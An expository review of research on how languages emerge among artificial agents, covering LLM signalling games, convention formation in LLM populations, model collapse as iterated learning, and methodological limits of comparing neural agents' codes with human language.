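Every agent in the population experiments began without a language. A large language model has already learned from human text, and it can play a signalling game with no further training. In *From Signals to Structure*, the source of the notebook experiment, the program writes a new prompt for each turn. The sender's prompt contains the rules, the object names (such as *red_circle_small*), the recent rounds and the target, and the model continues it with a message. The receiver's prompt contains the message instead of the target, and the model continues it with a choice. The model adapts by finding patterns in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning.

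The text also supplies much of what untrained networks have to learn. The object names already separate colour, shape and size. The sender is instructed to use the same code each time for the same object and different codes for different objects. Untrained networks learn to do both only because they lose rounds otherwise.

Researchers can use untrained networks to study how a code arises among learners that start without one, whereas language models let them study how learners that already have a language change a new one. The students who learned alien names in 2008 also already had a language. Galke and Raviv warn that most similarities between people and language models may come from training on human text. A compositional code from a language model is therefore weak evidence about where compositionality comes from. A difference from people is more informative, because the training text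 should have made the model more like them.

### An artificial language in the prompt

In *Searching for Structure*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef (2024) had pairs of Llama 3 70B models learn and use an artificial language for 27 objects. Each object had one of three shapes and one of three colours, and appeared alone, in a pair or in a group of three. The starting words were random strings of syllables such as *watopo*.

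The models learned the language from a prompt that listed 15 objects with their words. The prompt ended with another object whose word was missing, and the model supplied the word. When a model had to choose between objects, the researchers filled in each candidate in turn and took the one to which the model assigned the highest probability, because such models answer multiple-choice questions unreliably.

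Two models then played four rounds of 30 games, taking turns as speaker and listener. After each game, the new word replaced the old one in the list. Finally, each model named all 27 objects, including 12 that had not appeared in the games.

Over 15 runs, pairs won about 70% of games in the first round and 75% later, where guessing would win 25%. Topographic similarity rose from round to round, and the words increasingly reused the same letter sequences. Models with more structured languages also named new objects more systematically (a correlation of 0.74). In the most structured language, *ginupepi* meant two of the second shape, *ginupitite* three of it, and *wipupepi* two of the third shape. Colour hardly affected the words. The languages in the 2008 human chains also lost colour, but here the researchers suspect the cause is that models neglect the middle of their input.

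Much of the structure probably arose because, during the games, the list left out the object that the model had to name, so the model always had to work out the word from the other 14. An arbitrary word can't persist under these conditions, because nothing in the other entries predicts it. This setup would favour predictable words with almost any learner that looks for patterns, so it could produce structure even without the bias towards structure that Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest the models may have. The omission may also have made the listener's task easier. If the list had words for all the wrong candidates, the listener could pick the one without a word, as children do when they hear *dax*. That could be why pairs already won 70% of games when their words had no structure.

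The words also grew longer with use, whereas people usually shorten theirs.

### Eight generations of models

The researchers then ran six chains of eight generations, in which new models learned some of the words that the previous pair had produced in its final test. The words quickly became easier to reproduce, but the pairs didn't win more games. The words also grew longer still, and more objects shared a word, so the proportion of distinct words in each vocabulary fell from 71% at the start to 52% at the end.

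In this study, the languages clearly gained compositional structure from the games within a generation. Across generations, topographic similarity rose too little to rule out chance, even though the researchers always passed on the more structured of the two vocabularies. *From Signals to Structure* nonetheless describes the study as one in which holistic languages gained compositional structure over generations.

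Kouwenhoven and colleagues attribute the long, ambiguous words to a lack of memory pressure, since the list never came close to filling the prompt. That may explain the length, but a shortage of memory would not make words less ambiguous. They mention two other explanations that fit the ambiguity better. The models had little reason to avoid misunderstandings, because a lost game only changed a 1 to a 0 in the object's entry. The models also always wrote the most likely word. Once two objects shared a word, it appeared twice in the list and became more likely for a third.

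### People and models as partners

In a follow-up, *Shaping Shared Languages*, the team compared pairs of people, pairs of models and mixed pairs in the same kind of game. They assessed the languages using topographic similarity and Conklin and Smith's measures of variation. All three kinds of pair developed vocabularies that let them communicate reliably. The models' languages differed subtly from the human ones, and the mixed pairs' languages were closer to the human ones. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) likewise describes the mixed pairs' conventions as more aligned with people's.

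The reason may be that a language model tends to continue whatever pattern its prompt contains. When its partner is a person, the prompt includes some of that person's words, and the model's own words may come to resemble them. The researchers conclude that training should include interaction with people and could use successful communication as a reward. The evidence for this is limited because the human and model languages were already similar, so mixed pairs had little to adjust.

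### Twenty-four agents and one letter

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli studied whether larger groups of models agree on a name in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024). Their game derives from Steels's simulations of the 1990s. The program repeatedly draws two of 24 agents at random, and each of the two picks one of ten letters. If the letters match, both gain 100 points; if not, both lose 50. An agent's prompt shows its last five games and does not mention a group.

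The researchers tested four models from 2023 and 2024, and every agent in a group ran on the same model. With three of the four models, the whole group was using the same letter by about the fifteenth round. Groups of 200 agents also agreed on a letter.

Some letters won far more often than others. To find out why, the researchers reduced the choice to Q and M. With no history, agents running on Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time, which could be chance. After a match, an agent nearly always kept its letter, and after a mismatch it nearly always switched to its partner's. If every agent followed this rule strictly, the two letters would stay balanced, because each mismatch would turn one Q into an M and one M into a Q.

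The balance tipped in the third game, among agents that had failed twice:

| First game | Second game | Chance of switching to the partner's latest letter |
|---|---|---|
| Played Q, partner played M | Played M, partner played Q | 45% (to Q) |
| Played M, partner played Q | Played Q, partner played M | 85% (to M) |

The two histories are the same except that the letters are swapped, so an unbiased agent would switch equally often in both. Averaged over all likely histories, agents chose M 56% of the time in their third game. More agents then encountered M and succeeded with it, so the group was likely to settle on it.

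Flint Ashery and colleagues conclude that a group can develop a bias that its members lack. Their own figures suggest a narrower reading: each agent has the bias but shows it only once it has a history. Testing a single agent with no history will miss the bias, which still matters for anyone checking models one at a time. Interaction amplifies the bias, much as repeated learning amplified the weak preferences of Dowman and colleagues' simulated learners.

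The researchers also added agents that always used the other letter. The share needed to convert the whole group ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. In comparable experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any of these agents.

### Did the models already know the game?

Language models' training data includes research on conventions. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the agents might be repeating what they learned from it about how such games turn out. They showed the prompt to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what it resembled. Most recognised a coordination game and answered that the best move after a match is to repeat it. Fewer predicted that everyone would converge. Barrie and Törnberg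 add that disguising the letters wouldn't help, because the structure of the game would still be recognisable.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that the models identified a different game from the one they were playing. When asked, every model tested identified the prompt as describing two players. The advice to stick with the first match is good for a fixed pair, but in a group it would leave different pairs stuck on different letters. Knowledge of the game also doesn't determine which letter should win, and it can't explain why a group would abandon a letter that already worked.

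The reply is convincing about the favourite letters and the reversals but less so about agreement itself. A model that knows it should match its partner has learned from people much of what an untrained agent would have to discover, even if it has never read about this particular game. Barrie and Törnberg point out that people have the same problem to some degree, since economics students are more likely to reach the textbook outcome in coordination games.

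### Pressures on a language model

Galke and Raviv compare what pushes untrained networks and language models towards human-like languages. The table condenses their comparison.

| Pressure | Networks trained from nothing | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Being understood | The main goal of training | Absent from training on text; enters only when people rate the model's answers |
| Saving effort | Absent unless researchers charge for length | Absent; length follows the training text and the ratings, which tend to favour long answers |
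| Being easy to learn | Researchers add it by replacing agents | Networks tend to find simple solutions first |
| Limited memory | Absent; networks can memorise an unstructured code | Vast capacity in the weights, but during a game only what fits in the prompt |
| One network for speaking and listening | Researchers have to link the two | Built in |

The first row overstates the role of the ratings. People rate an answer on whether it is helpful, not on whether they could pick out the right object from it. Also, during a game, a failure can affect a model with fixed weights only if the text mentions it. The second row is consistent with the way words grew longer in Kouwenhoven and colleagues' games. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* describes a 2025 study in which models that handle pictures and text developed efficient conventions only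 when the researchers optimised for both success and the cost of messages.

The last row helps explain why groups of language models agree so readily. In most of these games, both agents are copies of one model, so they share far more than any two speakers do. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* therefore paired models from two different companies. An optimiser rewrote each agent's instructions after seeing only that agent's games. In one game, the objects were strings of four letters, and the messages had room for exactly three symbols per letter. Successful pairs developed a code that used three symbols for each letter, and they could apply it to objects they had not seen before. The code still worked after the researchers removed the record of recent rounds, because its rules were now in the instructions.

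In a harder game, the objects were strings of three letters from an alphabet of six, and a message had eight symbols of two kinds. Encoding each letter separately would take three symbols per letter, or nine in total, which is one too many. The models could still fit the 216 objects into the 256 possible messages by treating each object as a number in base six. If an object's letters stand for 1, 4 and 3, its number is 1 × 36 + 4 × 6 + 3 = 63, or 00111111 in binary. Some pairs of models found such a code, but only after the researchers penalised the sender for reusing messages, kept successful rounds in the receiver's record and optimised the sender first.

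A code like this depends on arithmetic that the models learned from people, and it is hard to recognise with the usual measures. The object 1, 4, 4 is number 64, so its message is 01000000. It differs from the previous object in one letter, but their messages differ in seven of eight symbols. The code is perfectly regular but would still score poorly on topographic similarity.

### When models learn from models

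Iterated learning also happens outside these games, whenever developers train a new model on text that an older one wrote. Without fresh human text, this leads to model collapse, in which the output loses variety and eventually quality. Popular Science's *AI trained on AI churns out gibberish garbage* describes a 2024 experiment published in *Nature*, in which researchers trained a series of ten models, each after the first on the output of the one before it. When prompted with a paragraph about church architecture, the last model kept repeating the phrase "black@tailed jackrabbits".

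*AI model collapse might be prevented by studying human language transmission* (2024), a letter to *Nature* by Kenny Smith, Simon Kirby and two colleagues, connected model collapse with the experiments on chains of human learners. When nobody in a chain has to be understood, the language ends up with a few words for everything, as in the first 2008 experiment. A model that trains on its own text also has no listener who needs to understand it.

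Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, tested this idea with two seven-billion-weight models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. In each of ten generations, a model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers trained the next model on some or all of them. Training always started from the same original model, so only the text passed from one generation to the next. Some chains kept every passage, some kept a random 70%, and some kept the 70% that a larger model rated best. The larger model checked whether a reader could answer questions from the passage, whether the passage contradicted itself and whether a summary kept its meaning.

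They measured compositionality with a version of topographic similarity for sentences, which asks whether sentences with similar roles for who did what to whom also have similar grammar. For regularity they used 200 English verbs, half of them irregular. These are the results for LLaMA-2:

| Generation | Compositionality, all text kept | Compositionality, best 70% kept | Share of regular verb forms, all text kept |
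|---|---|---|---|
| Human starting text | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Without a filter, compositionality rose for three generations and then fell below its starting point, while verbs became steadily more regular. *Wringed* replaced *wrung* by the third generation, but the much more common *went* lasted until the tenth. Rhetorical questions and other constructions that depend on context disappeared before basic sentence patterns. A random filter made no difference (0.33 at the end), so the benefit came from the choice of passages rather than from having fewer of them.

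The initial rise matters most to Guo and colleagues, because ordinary accounts of collapse predict only decline. They attribute it to pressure to be simple, before the lack of pressure to be understood outweighs that effect. To check that the rise didn't come only from removing messy human text, they repeated the experiment with artificial text that was already fully regular. The score rose from 0.52 to 0.54, then fell to 0.33. An increase of 0.02 is weak support for such a central claim, but the later fall is large in every unfiltered chain.

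### Why rare forms disappear first

Some of the loss comes from how the models generate text, and explaining that part doesn't require a theory of language evolution. Guo and colleagues used a temperature of 0.8, which makes likely words even more likely. They also limited the model's choices to the smallest set of most likely words whose probabilities add up to at least 95%.

Suppose that a verb has two past-tense forms, and that 90% of the text uses the common one and 10% the rare one. A temperature of 0.8 raises each probability to the power of 1/0.8 and rescales:

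$$\frac{0.1^{1.25}}{0.9^{1.25} + 0.1^{1.25}} \approx 0.06$$

If the next model learns these frequencies exactly, its own temperature setting turns 6% into about 3%. The common form then has 97% of the probability, which is above the 95% limit, so the model never produces the rare form, and it disappears within two generations. Real models lose rare forms more slowly because each one starts from the original model, which still gives them some probability. Temperatures below 1 make such models behave more like learners who maximise than learners who sample, so their chains should exaggerate preferences instead of just reproducing them.

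Some forms can disappear without any loss of meaning, as when *wringed* replaces *wrung*, but others cannot. In *Losing our Tail, Again*, Vanmassenhove (2025) describes an earlier experiment on machine translation into French in which repeated training eliminated *présidentes*, the word for several female presidents. Vanmassenhove argues that human transmission makes languages more systematic without making them less expressive, while current models drop rare forms whether or not anyone needs them.

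### Chains that settle

Other simulated chains end in stable languages. In *Image, Word and Thought* (2026), agents pass on a language for 128 glyphs. Each glyph has its own code made of meaningful parts, and the language stays the same from generation to generation. Jarvis and colleagues' deep networks also kept their structured language for many generations.

*An iterated learning model of language change* (2024) suggests what the difference might be. Its pupils also practise alone, like those of De Ponte and colleagues, and this practice discourages ambiguous signals, as a listener would. The best number of training examples grows in proportion to the size of the language's meanings and signals. A language model that trains on text has no separate list of meanings to recover, so a sentence that has lost a distinction is as good a training example as one that has kept it.

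On this account, Guo and colleagues' quality filter works because it acts as a listener. But in every generation the filter also uses the judgement of a larger model trained on human text. What that model learned from human text could preserve structure even if being understood had nothing to do with it. A filter that scored passages only for their resemblance to human writing would help to tell the two explanations apart. Guo and colleagues repeated the scoring with a model from another family and got the same effect, but that model had also learned from human text. Ten generations are also too few to show where the filtered chain ends up, since its score had already slipped from 0.51 to 0.48.

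A small amount of outside information can have a large effect. Tom's Guide's *AI is destroying itself with 'data cannibalism'* reports a May 2026 study in *Physical Review Letters* that used statistical models much simpler than a chatbot. A model trained only on its own output always collapsed, but adding one real observation always prevented this, however much generated data surrounded it. Preserving a language takes more than preventing total collapse, though, and a single human sentence could hardly keep *présidentes*, rhetorical questions and *wrung* in use.

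## What can these experiments show about human language?

The students who learned alien names already spoke a language, and a language model is trained on more human text than any student has read, so neither can show what a learner without a language would do. Linguists can't find out by experiment either, because they can't ethically raise children in silence or alter one part of a brain to see how speech changes. Boldt and Mortensen argue in their review of the field that this lack of experiments is why linguists still dispute how much of language comes from biology and how much from experience. A few languages have arisen under observation, such as Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children created after a school brought them together, but researchers can't repeat those events with more children or with children who have shorter memories.

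Neural agents start with random weights and no language. A researcher can change their memory, partners or goals one at a time, rerun the experiment, and inspect every weight and activation. Boldt and Mortensen argue that deep networks favour particular languages less strongly than older, hand-built agents did, so a pattern in the resulting language is less likely to come directly from the agents' design.

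Artificial agents that start without a language can still have preferences. *Co-evolution of language and agents in referential games* (2020) notes that what is learnable depends on the learner's biases, and reports that the best languages emerged when the agents' designs evolved together with the language. Experiments with adults can still be useful even though adults already have a native language. Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which people reshaped made-up languages to keep linked words close together, whatever word order their native language preferred.

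### The missing human constraints

In 2022 Galke and colleagues argued that neural agents could inform research on human language once they had the constraints that people have. They compared 13 earlier studies and found only one in which the agents took turns speaking and listening, as participants in human experiments usually do. Most agents also had enough capacity to memorise any code.

Later experiments supported part of this proposal, since linking each agent's speaking to its listening restored an effect of group size. But Galke and Raviv noted in 2024 that researchers had tested such remedies only separately. In a population of agents with all of them, one remedy might still undo the effect of another.

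### Matching a known answer

A serious objection to this way of working is that researchers know in advance what human languages look like. When their agents fail to develop a familiar feature, they add a constraint, adjust or replace it until the feature appears, and then offer it as the explanation. The work could hardly end differently, because they stop only when they get a match. In the plainest cases the constraint almost restates the result, as when a penalty on long messages produces short ones. A sceptic would object to the same flexibility that Galke and Raviv praise when they say simulations can be "tweaked to replicate human behavioral patterns".

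A match between a simulation and human language is weaker evidence when the researchers have tried many versions of the simulation. Suppose a constraint has nothing to do with a feature of human language, but each version has a one-in-five chance of showing the feature anyway. A match on the first attempt would be fairly surprising. With ten independent versions, however, the chance of at least one match is $1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$, so a match is almost no evidence that the constraint explains the feature. Readers can't do this calculation for a published result unless they know how many versions the researchers tried.

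Readers can sometimes see part of the search for settings. To test whether limited capacity affects word order, Zhang and colleagues compared speakers with hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 numbers. The smallest communicated too badly to use. They chose 256 as the "limited" size partly because its speakers still communicated well, and partly because those speakers used different word orders from the largest ones. Because they picked a size that changed behaviour, they were almost certain to find that size made a difference. They weren't selecting for a human-like difference, though, and they didn't find one in both of the languages they tested.

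### Sufficient, necessary, and true of people

Even when an artificial language matches human language without anyone having tuned it to, the match may support less than it seems to. If agents with a constraint develop some feature and otherwise identical agents don't, the constraint is sufficient for the feature in agents of that kind under the same conditions. Varying that one constraint can't show that it is necessary, because something else might also produce the feature. The experiment also doesn't show that the constraint produced the feature in people, who could have both even if the feature came from something else.

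Compositional codes have emerged when new learners kept replacing old ones, when an agent with few symbols forgot earlier exchanges, and when several senders each saw part of a scene, so none of these conditions is necessary. Boldt and Mortensen think that learning across generations has the broadest support, because the evidence for it comes from mathematical models, experiments with people and neural networks. They argue that it might outweigh other causes, such as the agents' capacity, which calls into question studies that leave it out. Those studies can still show that another cause is sufficient, but not which cause mattered in human history.

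Agents can also match a human pattern for a different reason than humans do. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, agents learned a verb-first language in which half of the sentences kept the verb close to its subject and object. After the agents had communicated, 89% of sentences did, and the share had risen in 38 of 40 runs. If the researchers had tested only this language, they would probably have concluded that the agents shared the human preference for short distances. They could tell only from the verb-last language that the agents were simply putting short phrases first.

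### When a match is good evidence

A match with human language is stronger evidence if the constraint came from independent evidence. Psychologists already knew that listeners start guessing at the meaning of a sentence before it ends. Zhang and colleagues built this habit into their agents, and their reward for early understanding did not include the distance between words. The share of short-distance sentences was 35 percentage points higher in the verb-first language, and 48 points higher in the verb-last one, than when listeners waited for the end of the sentence. The two languages need opposite orders to keep linked words close, so a simple habit such as putting the short phrase first can't explain both results.

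In the same study, noise and limited capacity also had good psychological motivation, but neither produced the human preference in both languages. If researchers could get any result they wanted from these simulations, these more obvious candidates should have worked.

The result is still fragile. Agents with impatient listeners communicated badly under the earlier experiment's settings, so the researchers enlarged the networks and slowed their learning. Agents built from gated networks, which control more precisely what they remember, never communicated reliably with impatient listeners, even after extensive tuning. The main finding therefore comes from one simple kind of recurrent network.

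Comparing agents with and without a constraint shows what the constraint does inside the model. To learn whether it does the same in people, researchers need the model to predict something they don't already know, and then test that prediction on people. *Models of symbol emergence in communication* (Zubek, Korbak and Raczaszek-Leonardi, 2023) describes an example. In 2003, Smith, Kirby and Brighton simulated generations of very simple networks, in which each learner saw only some of the previous one's signals, and compositional languages emerged. Five years later, Kirby and colleagues tried the same scheme on people.

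Zubek and colleagues call the human results similar to the simulation's, which slightly overstates the match, since word parts appeared only after the experimenters began filtering out ambiguous names. Still, the simulation came first, so nobody could have adjusted it to fit the human data, and the experiment showed where the simulation was incomplete.

Most neural studies instead replicate an existing human experiment. Zhang and colleagues recommend this because it helps researchers check whether the agents' behaviour fits a proposed human mechanism, but they warn that networks can produce the same pattern through a different mechanism. Their own result suggests a new test with people. If impatient listeners cause speakers to keep linked words together, people should keep them closer when a partner has to guess after every word than when the partner waits for the whole sentence.

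### Choices that can decide the result

Researchers make many decisions that they don't think of as constraints, but these can matter as much as the constraints they set out to test.

- **The symbols.** Experimenters usually fix the vocabulary and the maximum message length in advance. Rita and colleagues note that smaller limits force agents to compress information and so push them towards more structured codes. A researcher who chooses a small vocabulary for convenience may get structure and credit something else.
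- **The size of a batch.** Rita and colleagues recommend that agents play 512 or 1,024 rounds before each adjustment of their weights. Boldt and Mortensen (2025), in *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language*, chose 32 because it made the best use of computing time. People can learn from a single exchange. In the populations of Toquebiau and colleagues, larger batches made agents agree less, so this technical choice can change the language.
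- **The network.** Rita and colleagues advise simple designs because they think the design matters less than the task, the data or the training goal. Yet noise changed the word order of Zhang and colleagues' simple recurrent agents and had no notable effect on their gated ones. Boldt and Mortensen also found that replacing one kind of gated network with another made the languages considerably more human-like by their measure.
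- **The memory of a language model.** How well the agents in *From Signals to Structure* did depended on what notes they kept. The study points out that the earlier work it reviews did not vary memory in a controlled way.
- **The definition of success.** Lazaridou and Baroni warn that complex agents often succeed with very opaque codes, so a high score says little about whether a code resembles language.

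Simple mistakes can also go unnoticed. In their 2025 experiments, Boldt and Mortensen meant to present each value of a feature as a separate category. Because of a programming error, the agents received plain numbers instead, so value 5 was closer to value 4 than to value 1. The agents seemed to have no trouble with the game, so their success did not reveal the error.

Zubek and colleagues question the game itself, arguing that most models treat meaning as a mapping from signals to things and so study language only as a way of describing the world. Lewis was more interested in how people coordinate what they do. Zubek and colleagues counted 138 uses of "coordination" and 11 of "information" in his 1969 book. In a 2010 book by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who recast the game in terms of information, they counted 7 and 358.

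If agents can win only by identifying objects, they have no use for promises, questions or deliberate ambiguity. Zubek and colleagues therefore think larger networks and richer environments won't be enough to explain language. Their criticism limits what signalling games can show, but it doesn't undermine a careful experiment on word order or word length.

### Scoring resemblance to human language

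Most researchers compare emergent and human languages one feature at a time. Boldt and Mortensen (2024), in *XferBench*, instead tried to give the whole language a single score. The idea is that practice on one language should help a network learn another if the two are alike. The procedure works as follows:

1. Collect 15 million symbols of messages in the emergent language, repeating them if there are too few.
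2. Train a small language model, with about 60 million weights, to predict each next symbol.
3. Replace the layers that tie the model to particular symbols, so that it keeps general habits of prediction but no vocabulary.
4. Train copies of this model on a small amount of Wikipedia text, one copy for each of ten languages, including Basque, Finnish, Japanese and Urdu.
5. Test each copy on new text in its language and average the ten results.

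The result for one language is the cross-entropy, which measures how badly the model predicts the text:

$$h = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(w_i \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1})$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens, and $p$ is the probability the model assigned to token $w_i$ given the tokens before it. Lower scores are better. Scores ranged from about 5.2 to 5.5, so the model's uncertainty was about the same as in a choice among 180 equally likely tokens at best and 240 at worst.

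Human languages scored best, and random symbols scored worst, even worse than no practice. Most emergent languages did about as well as nested brackets generated by a simple program. The bracket strings have no speakers and no meanings, so a similar score can't be evidence of a similar origin. One emergent language scored about as well as most of the others even though it came from a reconstruction game in which the agents got the whole object right in only 0.014% of rounds.

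The score can also conflict with the field's usual goals. In a perfectly compositional language with one symbol for each value of each feature, all symbols are equally common if all values are, as in the random text. Boldt and Mortensen therefore warn that such a language could score very badly, though they didn't test one.

### The search for the most human-like settings

In 2025 Boldt and Mortensen used the score to look for better settings for a standard signalling game. Their program ran the game 1,171 times over four searches, choosing new settings based on those that had scored well. It varied ten settings, including the vocabulary, message length, network size and number of distractors. The best languages scored better than every earlier emergent language the two researchers tested.

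The emergent languages even beat Hindi, though they remained well behind the other human languages. The Hindi result is probably due to how the software divides text into tokens. It used about 2.1 million tokens for a text that took 0.9 million in French and 0.47 million in Mandarin. The benchmark gives every language the same number of tokens, so the model received much less Hindi text.

The clearest pattern was that languages with low entropy scored badly, probably because a model can't learn much from text that is easy to predict. Entropy here measures how unpredictable a symbol is if one knows only how common each symbol is. High entropy didn't guarantee a good score, however. When the researchers searched for high entropy directly, the languages they found were good but clearly worse than those from the main search.

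Vocabulary size partly explains why earlier languages did poorly. Only one of eight earlier systems used more than 70 different symbols. The entropy of 70 symbols can't exceed $\log_2 70 \approx 6.1$ bits, even if all are equally common, whereas human text in these tests has about 11 bits. The best new languages had about 10,000 symbols available and used roughly 1,000 of them. The vocabularies in most experiments may be too small to show many properties of human language.

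The program selected the new languages for their resemblance to human languages, so the resemblance doesn't show that the same causes shaped both, and it isn't independent evidence that communication produced it. Boldt and Mortensen have a better argument that communication matters. At any given score, emergent and human languages tended to have about the lowest entropy possible, while languages generated by rules often had more, and nobody had trained the agents for either property. But Boldt and Mortensen acknowledge that they have found correlations and have not tested a theory that explains them.

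The best languages also still lacked the long tail of rare words found in human languages. Their common symbols were about equally frequent, and the rest hardly appeared. Boldt and Mortensen think this is because every kind of object in the game was equally likely. If they made some objects much more common than others, the word frequencies would probably look more human, but only because the experimenters had put the pattern into the objects.
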